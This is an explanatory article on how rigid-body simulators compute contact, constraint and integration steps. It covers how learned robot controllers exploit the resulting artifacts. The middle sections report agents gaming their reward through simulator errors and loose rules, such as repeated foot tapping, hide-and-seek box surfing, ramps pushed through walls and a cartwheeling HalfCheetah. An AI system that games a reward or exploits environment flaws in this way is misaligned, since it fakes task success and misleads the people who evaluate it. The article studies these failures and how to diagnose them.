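# How learned controllers exploit contact, constraint and integration errors in rigid-body simulators

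## How a rigid-body simulator computes one step

A rigid-body simulator, or physics engine, is software that updates the positions and velocities of solid bodies in small time steps. The bodies can move, turn and touch, but they never bend. Roboticists use simulators to test and train robots that are slow to build and expensive to break. Learning by trial and error takes far more practice than a real robot can supply. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) estimate that it takes days or years of simulation, or billions of calls to a simulator.

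A controller (or policy) is the learned function that maps what the robot senses to commands for its motors. A reward is a number that the training program computes after each step, such as the distance a walking robot has just covered. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Training adjusts the controller to increase the return.

That arrangement does not distinguish distance covered by good walking from distance covered because of errors in the engine's physics. An artifact is simulated motion or force that comes from the numerical method rather than the physics being modeled. An exploit is a learned behavior whose return depends on an artifact. Artifacts enter at particular places in the computation, which are easiest to find by following one time step, usually a few milliseconds, in the simulation of a four-legged robot whose foot is about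 to land.

### The state and the motor torques

A step begins with the robot's state (the position and velocity of every part) and the controller's latest command. Engines represent the state in one of two ways.

In maximal coordinates, every link of the robot is a free body with six coordinates, three for position and three for orientation, and extra equations hold neighboring links together. A robot with a trunk and twelve hinged links has 13 × 6 = 78 coordinates. Each hinge removes five of them, 60 in all, which leaves 18 ways to move. Generalized coordinates describe only these 18, using six coordinates for the trunk and one angle per hinge. Links cannot separate at a hinge in generalized coordinates because joint angles cannot represent a gap between them. In maximal coordinates, they can separate slightly whenever the engine solves the joint equations inexactly. The larger problem also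 takes longer to solve, as Le Lidec and colleagues point out, and several engines have moved to generalized coordinates for that reason. *Computation*, a chapter of the manual for Google DeepMind's engine MuJoCo, advises against building joints out of constraint equations, which it describes as a habit of game engines and as both slower and less accurate. Generalized coordinates still require constraint equations for joint limits and for mechanisms whose links form a closed loop.

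The engine then turns the command into torques. For a simple motor in MuJoCo, the force is a linear function of the command and the joint's position and speed, so a few constants can describe either a plain torque motor or a servo that pulls toward a target angle. The engine adds gravity and the effects of rotation to these torques, then divides by the robot's inertia (a matrix, M, because a push on one joint accelerates others) to get the acceleration the robot would have if it touched nothing. It multiplies this acceleration by the time step and adds the result to the current velocity to get the free velocity, which it passes to the later stages.

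Some of the error at this stage comes from mismodeling real motors, which have delays and play in their gears. Some comes from the time step, because in the simplest schemes the engine computes the forces once, from the state at the start, and applies them unchanged for the whole step.

### Finding the contacts

Collision detection takes the positions and shapes of all the bodies and returns a list of contacts. For each pair of bodies that touch or nearly touch, the list holds a signed distance d (negative when they overlap), a point on each surface, and the normal (the direction in which the surfaces push each other apart). Most engines use the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm to find the distance between separated shapes and the Expanding Polytope Algorithm to find the depth of an overlap.

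Both algorithms work on convex shapes, which have no dents or holes. MuJoCo replaces a user's mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, unless the user cuts the object into convex pieces beforehand. A cup left whole therefore collides as if it were filled in. A box-shaped foot on a flat floor should have a contact near each of its four corners, but the general algorithms return only one point, on which the foot can rock. Engines therefore use special rules to add more points.

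*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kenny Erleben of eight ways of generating contact points on meshes, none of which gave correct contact information in every test case. The solver uses the contact normal without checking it, so if the normal is wrong, the solver can satisfy its equations accurately and still push a robot's foot in the wrong direction. The engine also looks for contacts only at discrete moments, so it may miss a contact entirely when a body is fast or thin.

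From the contact list the engine assembles the constraints. It builds a matrix J that converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points; the transpose of J converts contact forces back into joint torques. Joint limits go into the same system, and MuJoCo's solver handles them as contacts without friction. Combining J with the inertia gives the Delassus matrix, G = J M⁻¹ Jᵀ, which records how much an impulse at one contact changes the velocity at every contact. The velocity at the contacts when the step ends is then

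v⁺ = v_free + G f Δt

where f holds the contact forces and Δt is the time step. A push under the left front foot, in other words, alters what happens under the right rear one. The engine computes J and G from the positions at the start of the step and keeps them fixed, so a foot that rolls appreciably within the step gets slightly outdated leverage.

### The two laws of contact

The equation above has two unknowns, the forces f and the final velocities v⁺. The contact laws supply the other conditions needed to solve for them. Real contact forces come from atoms that repel one another and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform, but no robot simulator computes these interactions. The laws are what Beker and colleagues call phenomenological, meaning that they reproduce the effects of contact, such as keeping solids apart and taking energy out of sliding, without modeling the mechanism.

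The non-penetration law (the Signorini condition in the technical literature) relates the gap d between two surfaces to the normal force fₙ, the part of the contact force that pushes them apart:

d ≥ 0,  fₙ ≥ 0,  d · fₙ = 0

The gap d between two solids is never negative, so they do not overlap. The contact force between them is also never negative, so a floor can push a foot but not pull it. At least one of these two quantities is always zero, so the floor exerts no force on a foot in the air. A time-stepping simulator applies these conditions to the predicted gap at the end of the step, d + Δt · vₙ⁺, where d is the current gap and vₙ⁺ is the final velocity along the normal.

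Coulomb's law limits the sideways force fₜ:

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μ fₙ, and if the contact slips, fₜ = −μ fₙ · vₜ⁺ / ‖vₜ⁺‖

The friction coefficient μ is a property of the pair of surfaces. While the surfaces stick, the friction force can be anything up to μ times the normal force. Once they slip, the friction force equals that limit and points opposite to the slip. The allowed contact forces form a cone around the normal, called the friction cone.

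To see how the laws work together, suppose the landing foot behaves like a free mass of 1 kg. It is 1 mm above the floor, moving down at 1 m/s and forward at 0.3 m/s, and the time step is 2 ms. Gravity increases the downward velocity to 1.02 m/s, which without contact would leave the foot about 1 mm inside the floor. To end exactly on the surface, the foot must descend at 0.5 m/s (1 mm in 2 ms). The normal force must therefore remove 0.52 m/s in 2 ms, which takes 260 N. Stopping the forward motion in the same time would take 150 N. With μ = 0.5, friction can supply at most 130 N, so the foot slips and ends the step still moving forward at 0.04 m/s. With μ = 0.8, friction can supply up to 208 N, so the foot sticks.

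When the time step is halved to 1 ms, the foot almost reaches the floor unaided in the first step, with a normal force of only 10 N. The second step has to stop it completely, which takes about 1,010 N. In the 2 ms run, the force was 260 N in each of two steps. The total impulse is nearly the same in both runs, but the peak force differs by a factor of about four. Neither peak is the true one, because a perfectly rigid impact has no finite peak force. A reward that penalizes peak contact force would score these two identical landings very differently.

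### Why engines settle for approximate forces

The two laws are easy to solve by hand for one contact, but with many contacts, every force depends on every other. Each contact can separate, stick or slide, and the engine cannot determine which in advance, because the answer depends on the final velocity, which depends on the forces. Four box-shaped feet with four contact points each have 3¹⁶ combinations, about 43 million. No engine tries them all, so engines need another way to find the forces.

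Ordinary numerical methods are poorly suited to this problem. At zero gap the normal force can be anything from zero upward, so no formula can give the force from the gap. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the graph of each law as infinitely steep. The full problem is also nonconvex, so a method that gradually improves its answer can get stuck, and Beker and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves it in polynomial time. The MuJoCo developers call it NP-hard, but acknowledge that this concerns the worst case and that typical cases may be quick to solve.

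Contact forces sometimes have no unique solution. A 40 N box resting on its four corners can be held up by 10 N at each corner, or by 20 N at two opposite corners and nothing at the others. The motion is the same, but a simulated force sensor under one corner would read 0, 10 or 20 N depending on the solver's first guess and the order in which it visits the contacts. Le Lidec and colleagues saw the same problem in the horizontal forces on a cube at rest on a plane, where solvers that handle contacts one by one produced opposing friction forces that acted to stretch the cube. With friction, even the motion can have more than one solution, and a solution may not exist for bodies wedged between opposing surfaces.

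Engines handle these difficulties by changing the problem or by stopping the solver before it converges. They can linearize the problem by replacing the round friction cone with a pyramid, which makes friction depend on the direction of sliding. They can use a convex relaxation, a simplified contact problem that convex optimization methods can solve reliably, but in which sliding contacts lift slightly off the surface. They can also soften the contact, so that the size of the gap determines a single contact force. When they must run in real time, nearly all engines stop the solver after a fixed number of passes.

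Stopping the solver early can leave contact forces far too small. A common method, projected Gauss–Seidel, goes through the contacts in turn, sets each force as if all the others were already correct, cuts it back to the friction cone if necessary, and then repeats. Suppose a 10 kg block rests on a 0.1 kg block on the floor, and the solver starts from zero force. The first pass sets the floor force to 1 N, enough to support only the small block. Each later pass adds only part of the large block's weight. After ten passes the floor force is 9.4 N, though the stack weighs 99 N, so the blocks sink. With two blocks of equal mass, ten passes would reach 99.9 percent of the correct force. Starting from the previous step's forces helps a lot when a stack is at rest, but less at the moment of a landing, when the old forces are wrong.

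Whether ten solver passes are enough depends on the masses and on how strongly the contacts affect one another, and both change with the robot's posture. This explains why two reports seem to disagree. According to the MuJoCo developers, ten passes on their softened version of the problem give results that are practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum for typical robot models. Le Lidec and colleagues tested a quadruped, a humanoid and a robot hand with a ball dropped into it, and found that the method reached moderate accuracy quickly but leveled off before high accuracy in the complex scenes. When they stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a one-gram cube, the contact-by-contact methods failed outright. Errors from an unfinished solve are also easy to miss, because with this kind of method the forces still lie inside the friction cone, as Beker and colleagues note, even though they are the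 wrong size.

### Soft and hard contact

A hard contact model forbids penetration and tries to remove any overlap within one step. Overlaps still occur when the solver stops before it converges or the engine detects a contact late. Removing a 1 mm overlap in a single 2 ms step requires a separating speed of 0.5 m/s that no motor supplied. Most engines therefore spread the correction over several steps, adding a velocity or force that pulls the bodies back toward a position the constraint allows. This is called error correction or Baumgarte stabilization.

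A soft contact model allows some penetration and pushes back like a damped spring. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a foot that carries 100 N rests 2 mm deep in the floor. Allowing this penetration makes the contact force rise gradually instead of abruptly, and it leaves only one way for a load to be divided among four corners.

The MuJoCo developers defend soft contact as better physics. They argue that all real materials deform and that the parts of a robot that touch the world are usually soft by design, so hard contact is also an approximation. Le Lidec and colleagues call MuJoCo's softness a numerical trick. MuJoCo sets it as a small fraction of the Delassus matrix's diagonal, which measures how easily the robot moves at the contact, but they argue that it should depend on the material of the sole. Both points are valid. Rubber feet are a good reason to use a soft model, and the MuJoCo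 developers do intend users to fit its parameters to real systems, but this doesn't justify using a stiffness that nobody has measured. The difference matters for a learned controller because an overlap stores energy like a compressed spring, and that spring may be much stiffer or softer than the real sole.

### The update

The solver passes its forces to the last stage, which computes the new velocities and then uses them to move every body. The rule for this update, called the integrator, introduces its own errors, which generally grow with the time step. Beker and colleagues contrast this approach, called time-stepping, with event-driven methods, which locate the moment of each impact and restart the calculation from there. Event-driven methods can be more accurate, but they take much more computation, and predicting every collision is impractical in a scene with many contacts. Nearly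 all robotics engines use time-stepping. Some offer a compromise. Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling* describes how this newer engine splits each step into several substeps.

MuJoCo also checks the positions, velocities and accelerations for invalid or extremely large values, and resets the state if it finds any. This catches a simulation that has diverged, but not a foot that gained 0.5 m/s from an overlap, because that is a normal speed for a foot. The next step starts from the new state, including any remaining overlap.

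MuJoCo computes each step deterministically. With the same MuJoCo version and processor type, the same complete state and motor commands produce exactly the same next state, including any artifacts. A controller that gains speed from a contact error once can gain it again by returning to that state and repeating the command.

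## Why training finds simulator errors

Training tries small changes to a controller's commands and keeps those that raise the return, including changes that exploit simulator errors. The controller can therefore learn to trigger an error more often and rely on it, even if the error is too small to matter in ordinary walking.

Suppose a four-legged robot walks at 10 cm/s, setting each foot down once a second, and a contact error slides its body forward by 1 mm at every landing. The error adds only 4 mm/s, which hardly matters. Sometimes random variation in the commands makes a foot tap the floor twice, which moves the body another millimeter. Training makes double taps more common, then triple taps. At 30 taps per foot per second, the error alone would move the robot at 12 cm/s, so it would no longer need to walk.

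Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and control programs of simulated creatures, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution would inevitably find and use any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces a similar concern to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote about learning that overfits to effects that occur only in simulation.

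### Why the best simulated return is too high

Picking the best of many controllers tends to overstate its merit even when none of them has learned a trick. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. Their argument concerns physical parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as masses and friction coefficients. A program draws n sets of parameters at random, averages each controller's return over them and picks the controller with the highest average. If J(θ, ξ) is the return of controller θ under parameters ξ, and E is the average over all the parameters that could come up, then

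bias = E[ max_θ (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The first term is the winner's score, averaged over many repetitions of the procedure. The second is the highest true average return of any controller. By Jensen's inequality, the first term cannot be smaller than the second, because in every repetition the winner scores at least as high as the truly best controller.

In a simple example, a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Controller A earns 10 on the slippery floor and 0 on the rough one, controller B does the reverse, and controller C earns 6 on both. C is best on average, with 6 against 5 for the others. But a program that tests the controllers on one random floor always picks A or B, with a score of 10. The bias is the gap between that score and C's average, which is 4. With two random floors, the winner scores 10 when the floors match, and C wins with 6 when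 they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the winner's expected score is 8 and the bias falls to 2. Muratore and colleagues prove that the winner's expected score never rises as the number of draws grows.

The bias also depends on the number of candidates. Suppose 1,000 controllers all have the same true return, and the simulator adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The controller with the highest simulated return will look about 3.2 s better than it is, on average. With ten controllers the average is 1.5 s, and with a million it is 4.9 s. The bias is smaller if the controllers differ in true return, because selection then depends partly on those differences. For 1,000 controllers whose true returns also have a standard deviation of s, it averages 2.3 s.

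Errors in real training are correlated, because each controller is a slight modification of an earlier one and similar controllers run into the same artifacts. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, most of the error is common to all the controllers and cannot affect which one ranks first, so the bias drops from 3.2 s to about 1.0 s. But the example understates the danger in that training moves toward higher returns instead of sampling controllers blindly. It can follow an artifact step by step, as with the tapping feet, to an error far larger than any in a random sample.

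The proof by Muratore and colleagues has a limit that matters here. It covers errors that average out over the random draws, whereas a flaw in the contact solver is present in every draw. For a fixed flaw, a simpler argument works without any probability. Write each controller's simulated return as its true return plus an error e. The winner's simulated return is at least as high as that of the truly best controller, so

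e(winner) − e(best) ≥ true return of best − true return of winner ≥ 0

The error therefore favors the controller with the highest simulated return at least as much as it favors the one with the best true performance. The difference in error between them is at least as large as the true performance lost by choosing the first. This loss may still be small, as it is when the error is about the same for all good controllers.

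Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, measured how well simulated returns predicted real ones for a 1.2 kg four-legged robot. They trained 2,304 controllers in MuJoCo, chose ten with simulated speeds spread between 13 and 23 cm/s, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. This result is consistent with selection bias, but chance could also have changed the order, because each controller ran only once and a power cable sometimes tangled in the robot's legs.

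### Telling an exploit from a bad reward or a loose rule

Two other kinds of failure can look much like an exploit on video, though their return does not depend on an artifact.

One cause of unintended behavior is a badly written reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, retells how an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as programmed, but it awarded points for hitting targets rather than for finishing.

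The other is an action or rule that allows something the designer never meant to allow. Simulated walking tasks usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed that rule and searched for varied ways of walking, a humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. The behavior they describe doesn't require an error in the physics.

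Dharna and colleagues separate gaming the reward from exploiting the environment, but their second group includes both actions that the task rules permit and physics errors. A designer can rule out those actions by changing the task rules, whereas fixing a physics error requires changing the numerical method or the contact model.

To test whether a controller exploits simulator errors, researchers can rerun it with more accurate numerics while keeping the task, reward and modeled physics the same. For example, they can halve the time step and run the contact solver until it converges, while holding each motor command for the same simulated time as before. If the extra return disappears, it depended on a numerical artifact.

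Any controller may do worse in a simulator slightly different from the one it trained in, so a test that solves the simulation more accurately should also be run on an ordinary controller with a similar return. A controller that passes may still exploit artifacts of the contact model, such as the slight lift of sliding contacts under a convex relaxation, which more accurate solving does not remove. Finding those exploits takes a different contact model or a second engine. Failure on a real robot is weaker evidence of an exploit, since the robot also differs from the simulation in its motors, masses and friction.

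### Box surfing and vanishing ramps

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned both behavior that the environment's rules allowed and behavior that exploited simulator errors. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simple round agents in MuJoCo. Seekers earned reward for keeping hiders in view, and hiders for staying out of sight. The agents could push themselves around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place.

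The teams went through six stages, starting with running and chasing. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began using a locked ramp to get on top of a box and then riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

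This "box surfing" works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it drags the box along. A person cannot do this, because their feet would have to push backward on the box to move them forward, whereas the agent's force has no such reaction. MuJoCo computes the consequences of the force it receives, so there is no reason to expect a smaller time step to stop the box. Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the explanation they quote from the OpenAI team points to the movement action, so it is a permission by the definition used here.

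In its post about the hide-and-seek project, OpenAI warned that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. The trade site Packt Hub listed the examples, including hiders that abused contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall. This motion was an artifact, since solids cannot pass through each other under the non-penetration law. Removing the ramps helped the hiders because seekers needed them to climb into a shelter.

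The published accounts attribute the vanishing ramps to contact physics but don't identify the specific error. The solver may have stopped too early, the soft contact may have given way under the load, or the engine may have computed the wrong direction in which to push the ramp out. The accounts also don't say when in training the behavior appeared, since it is not one of the six dated stages. Packt Hub mentions another trick whose cause has not been traced, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward.

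### A cartwheeling cheetah and a jittering ant

HalfCheetah is a standard MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged figure with six motors earns reward for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this task that uses neural networks to learn to predict the simulator's behavior, then plans its commands from those predictions. They automatically tuned the agent's hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and how many steps ahead it plans. Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel instead of running, which was far faster. With one tuning method, the top five agents averaged a return of around 50,000. Some runs became so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow, an error that occurs when a number grows too large for the computer to represent.

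An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a return of 50,000 means an average reward of 50 per step. If the reward is roughly the speed in meters per second, the cheetah averaged about 180 km/h.

No published account traces the failure to a specific error. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a bug in MuJoCo in one place and to a bug in the HalfCheetah environment in another. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, discusses the case in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* on Interconnects but doesn't name a faulty component. He defines exploitation as a solution with unintended behavior, a definition that would also cover problems caused by bad rewards and permissions.

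The overflow is a numerical failure, but the speed that came before it may not be an artifact. A simulated motor with a torque limit and no speed limit delivers more power the faster it turns, and the task has no air resistance, so a rolling body might keep accelerating even if the engine solved its equations perfectly. But at 50 m/s the cheetah travels half a meter in each of the task's 10 ms physics steps, so contact errors could easily arise and add to its speed. Repeating the cartwheel with a much shorter time step would help distinguish these explanations.

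Lupu and colleagues came closer to finding a cause with the Open Ant. In early experiments, their controllers earned high rewards by switching the motors rapidly between extremes, which made the feet jitter and moved the simulated robot forward. The physical robot could not reproduce this. The team then sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors without any learned controller and watched whether the robot slid along the ground. They stopped the sliding by changing two MuJoCo settings, solref and solimp, which control the softness and damping of contacts.

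Changing the contact model's settings removed the motion, which is good evidence that the contact model was responsible. But the same settings describe both the numerical method and the material, so this doesn't show whether the solver computed the forces inaccurately or computed them accurately for a floor with the wrong softness. The motors may also have contributed to the failure on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues found that their simulated motor control reacted too aggressively to small errors, and they added a lag with a time constant of 0.12 s.

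More recently, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag, and the controllers often moved strangely (*An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*). They write that some of these motions may exploit the contact model and others may just be poor play, and that they have not yet separated the two. The reward could also explain some of the diving, because a tag counts when the robots come within half a meter of each other, and it ends the episode. A pursuer can therefore throw itself forward without having to land safely.

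### What makes an exploit easier to find

A controller's command rate limits how often it can trigger an artifact. In the foot-tapping example, 30 taps per second require at least 60 commands per second, because each tap needs one command to lower the foot and one to raise it. A controller limited to ten commands per second could tap at most five times per second and would gain 2 cm/s from the error, much less than it gains by walking.

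A lag in the motors has a similar effect. In the Open Ant's later experiments, the controller issued a command every 0.12 s, so its fastest back-and-forth motion was about 4 cycles per second. If the added lag behaves like a first-order filter, it reduces motion at that rate to about 30 percent of its original size and motion at one cycle per second to 80 percent, so it suppresses jitter much more than walking. Lupu and colleagues also changed the contact settings, so their results don't show how much the lag alone would have helped.

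Torque limits matter because stronger motors can press a foot deeper into a soft floor. The energy stored in a springy contact is F²/(2k), where F is the force and k the stiffness. With k = 50,000 N/m, a force of 100 N stores 0.1 J and a force of 200 N stores 0.4 J. The motors supply this energy, and the simulated contact returns it, whereas a real sole might absorb most of it. None of these experiments varied the torque limit alone, so the effect is expected but not measured.

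The evidence on search effort is better. Box surfing took more than three times as many episodes to appear as the first use of ramps, so a designer who had stopped at 100 million episodes would have seen nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues also varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each update of the controller. Controllers trained with batches of 32,000 or more learned to lock ramps away, while those trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 did not learn this in the episodes allowed.

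How the search treats temporary failure also affects which behaviors it finds. The tuning method that produced returns near 50,000 in HalfCheetah trains a population of agents and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, including the experience they have collected. When the method tuned the settings for learning the model, copying only the networks and not the experience reduced the top agents' average return by 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped sharply. When that version tuned the planner, its agents learned to run fast but never to cartwheel, because a cheetah has to fall over before it can start to roll and returning to the checkpoints kept undoing the falls.

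## Time steps, integrators and energy from nowhere

The integrator, the rule that turns forces into new velocities and positions, can add energy to a simulated robot even when every force is correct. It treats quantities such as the force on a leg or the speed of a foot as constant during each time step. This does little harm when the motion changes little within a step, but a learned controller can move the joints much faster than the designer expected when choosing the step.

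### A spring that gains energy

A mass on a frictionless spring is a good test of an integrator because its energy should never change. Many parts of a simulated robot also behave like springs, including soft contacts and motors that pull toward a target angle. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k oscillates at angular frequency ω = √(k/m). For 1 kg on a spring of 40,000 N/m, ω is 200 radians per second, or about 32 oscillations per second.

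Let x be the displacement, v the velocity and h the time step (Δt in the earlier formulas). The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes both updates from the old state:

x⁺ = x + h v
v⁺ = v − h ω² x

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

E⁺ = (1 + ω²h²) E

With ω = 200 per second and a 2 ms step, ωh is 0.4 and the energy grows by 16 percent per step. It doubles in about five steps and is nearly 1,700 times too large after a tenth of a second. Halving the step reduces the growth to 4 percent per step, but the energy still rises 50-fold over the same tenth of a second.

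Semi-implicit Euler, also called symplectic Euler, makes one change. It computes the new velocity first and uses it to update the position:

v⁺ = v − h ω² x
x⁺ = x + h v⁺

This rule exactly conserves Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv, a quantity close to the energy, but not the energy itself. As long as ωh is below 2, a constant Q keeps the energy between Q/(2 + ωh) and Q/(2 − ωh). At ωh = 0.4, the energy therefore fluctuates without drifting, and its maximum is at most 1.5 times its minimum. At ωh = 1.9, the maximum can be up to 39 times the minimum, so a simulation can be stable and still very inaccurate.

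Above ωh = 2, the bound no longer holds and the mass overshoots further at every step. For ω = 200 per second, the limit corresponds to a step of 10 ms. At 10.5 ms, the oscillation soon grows by 88 percent per step.

Most simulators use semi-implicit Euler, according to Beker and colleagues, and it is the default in DART, an open-source robotics engine. The MuJoCo developers call it strictly better than explicit Euler, which their engine does not offer. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* warns that when a simulation explodes, jitters or drifts, the cause is often numerical and not a bug in the controller.

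### Strong damping and stiff motors

Damping can only remove energy from a real joint, but in a simulation it can add energy. Suppose a motor resists motion with a torque of d times the joint's speed, and the link it moves has inertia I. If the engine computes this torque from the old speed, then

v⁺ = (1 − hd/I) v

With a damping coefficient d = 1 N·m·s/rad, an inertia of 0.01 kg·m² and a 2 ms step, the link loses 20 percent of its speed per step, which is reasonable. With an inertia of 0.0005 kg·m², each step multiplies the link's velocity by −3, so the link reverses direction and its kinetic energy grows ninefold.

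A servo motor combines a spring (its position gain) with a damper (its velocity gain). With semi-implicit Euler and damping computed from the old speed, it is stable only if

(ωh)² + 2hd/I < 4

Damping therefore lowers the maximum stiffness at which the simulation stays stable, so adding damping to a jittery joint can make the jitter worse. Designers often aim for critical damping, which brings a joint to its target as fast as possible without overshooting. For a critically damped servo, the limit on ωh falls from 2 to 0.83, so with ω = 200 per second the longest stable step is about 4 ms instead of 10 ms.

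Real digital servos also hold a torque until the next update, so they can go unstable for the same reason. The simulated instability is an artifact only if the real servo updates faster than the simulated one, or if the real damping comes from something continuous, such as grease in the joint.

### What implicit and Runge–Kutta methods change

An implicit integrator computes a force from the state at the end of the step. For damping, this gives v⁺ = v/(1 + hd/I), which always reduces the speed. The light link that tripled its speed now slows to a fifth of its original speed. The engine has to solve an equation to find the new velocity. MuJoCo does this by adding h times a damping matrix to the robot's inertia, so a heavily damped joint responds as if it were heavier.

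Treating the spring implicitly as well removes the stability limit, but it takes energy out of the system. For the undamped spring, E⁺ = E/(1 + ω²h²), a loss of 14 percent per step at ωh = 0.4. A controller can exploit this loss too, for example by holding a stiff pose that would vibrate on a real robot but stays still in simulation because the integrator damps the vibration.

Runge–Kutta methods instead sample the forces several times within a step. The fourth-order version, RK4, computes the acceleration at the start, twice at the midpoint and once at the end, and averages the four values with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. *Systems and Simulation*, a lecture by Boedecker and Diehl at the University of Freiburg, compares one RK4 step with four short Euler steps, which need the same number of evaluations. The test problem is a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size.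 After one unit of time the correct value is 2.718, while the four Euler steps give 2.441 and the RK4 step gives 2.708.

At ωh = 0.4, RK4 loses only about 0.006 percent of the spring's energy per step, and it is stable up to ωh = 2.83. But each step needs four force evaluations, so for the same computing time semi-implicit Euler stays stable on a much stiffer spring.

RK4 is also accurate only if the time step is small enough for the motion. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, tested Acrobot, a standard training task with a two-link pendulum and no contact. The task uses RK4 with a step of 0.2 s. At that step, the energy drifted by 0.36 percent, enough to hide a 30 percent error in a link's mass from their energy-based test. At 0.05 s, the drift was about 850 times smaller.

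MuJoCo now offers five integrators, which differ mainly in the forces they treat implicitly:

| Integrator | Forces treated implicitly | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Joint damping | Older models |
| implicitfast | Most forces that depend on velocity | Most models |
| implicit | The same, plus the rotational forces between linked bodies | Multi-link pendulums and similar mechanisms |
| discrete | Damping and stiffness, solved together with contact | Stiff springs or servos that interact with contact |
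| RK4 | None | Systems that conserve energy or nearly do |

The "discrete" integrator dates from September 2026 and is still under development. It is the only one of MuJoCo's five integrators that treats stiffness implicitly, so position servos remain stable at time steps far beyond the usual limit. The choice of integrator can determine whether a simulation gains or loses energy. In one of MuJoCo's example models, a complicated pendulum, the motion diverges under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under implicit and conserves it well under RK4.

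Bullet, an open-source engine from the games industry, uses semi-implicit Euler for ordinary motion, as does NVIDIA's PhysX. The two engines offer different options for spinning bodies.

### Why contact limits accuracy

Higher-order methods get their accuracy by assuming that forces vary smoothly during the step, but a landing breaks that assumption. If a foot moving at 1 m/s hits the floor partway through a 2 ms step, an integrator that doesn't locate the impact can misplace the foot by up to 2 mm. Halving the step halves this error, whichever formula the integrator uses. Le Lidec and colleagues cite this loss of accuracy as a reason for using a simple integrator in their comparison.

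RK4 needs about six times as many steps to make the error a thousand times smaller when motion is smooth, but about a thousand times as many when there are impacts. Softening the contact helps only if the foot stays in contact for many time steps, so that the integrator can resolve the rising force.

Another approach is to let the step vary. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) describes an integrator that computes each step in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and estimates the error from the difference. If the estimate is too large, the integrator rejects the step and tries a shorter one. If the error grows as the cube of the step, for example, an estimate eight times the allowed error halves the step.

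Older variable-step methods become very slow on stiff contact, so robotics engines rarely use them. CENIC combines variable steps with a convex contact solver, and Kurtz and Castro report speeds comparable to those of MuJoCo and other fixed-step engines. They point out that a good fixed step depends on the sizes of the objects, the detail of their shapes, the contact stiffness and the control frequency, and that an unexpected event such as a dropped object can introduce faster motion than the user planned for. Training a controller routinely produces such events, because early controllers move erratically and later ones are optimized toward whatever motion increases reward.

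### Energy from spinning bodies

A spinning body can gain energy with no spring or contact involved. Unless its inertia is the same about every axis, a freely spinning body wobbles, as a badly thrown football does. With Ω for the spin and I for the inertia matrix, the wobble follows from the gyroscopic torque

τ = −Ω × (IΩ)

This torque is perpendicular to the spin, so it does no work and the energy should stay constant. But when the engine computes τ at the start of a step and holds it, the energy becomes

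E⁺ = E + ½h² τ·(I⁻¹τ)

The added term is never negative. A small body with moments of inertia of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴ kg·m², spinning at 100 rad/s about each of its first two axes, has 1.5 J of energy and gains 0.4 percent in one 2 ms step. The percentage grows with the square of the spin rate, so the gain accelerates.

This has happened in widely used engines. In the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), an older open-source engine, rotating bodies with unequal moments of inertia gained energy under the default settings. A patch posted on SourceForge fixed this by replacing the explicit calculation with an implicit one. In MuJoCo's own example of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope, the simulation quickly diverges under the Euler integrator. The implicit and implicitfast integrators avoid this, but they slightly damp a tumbling body.

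Bullet has one explicit and two implicit versions of the gyroscopic torque. According to a copy of its source code on Rust Digger, one of the implicit versions has been the default since release 2.83. A contributor to the forum thread *Modelling a gyroscope in Bullet* advises against the explicit version because it needs a very small time step.

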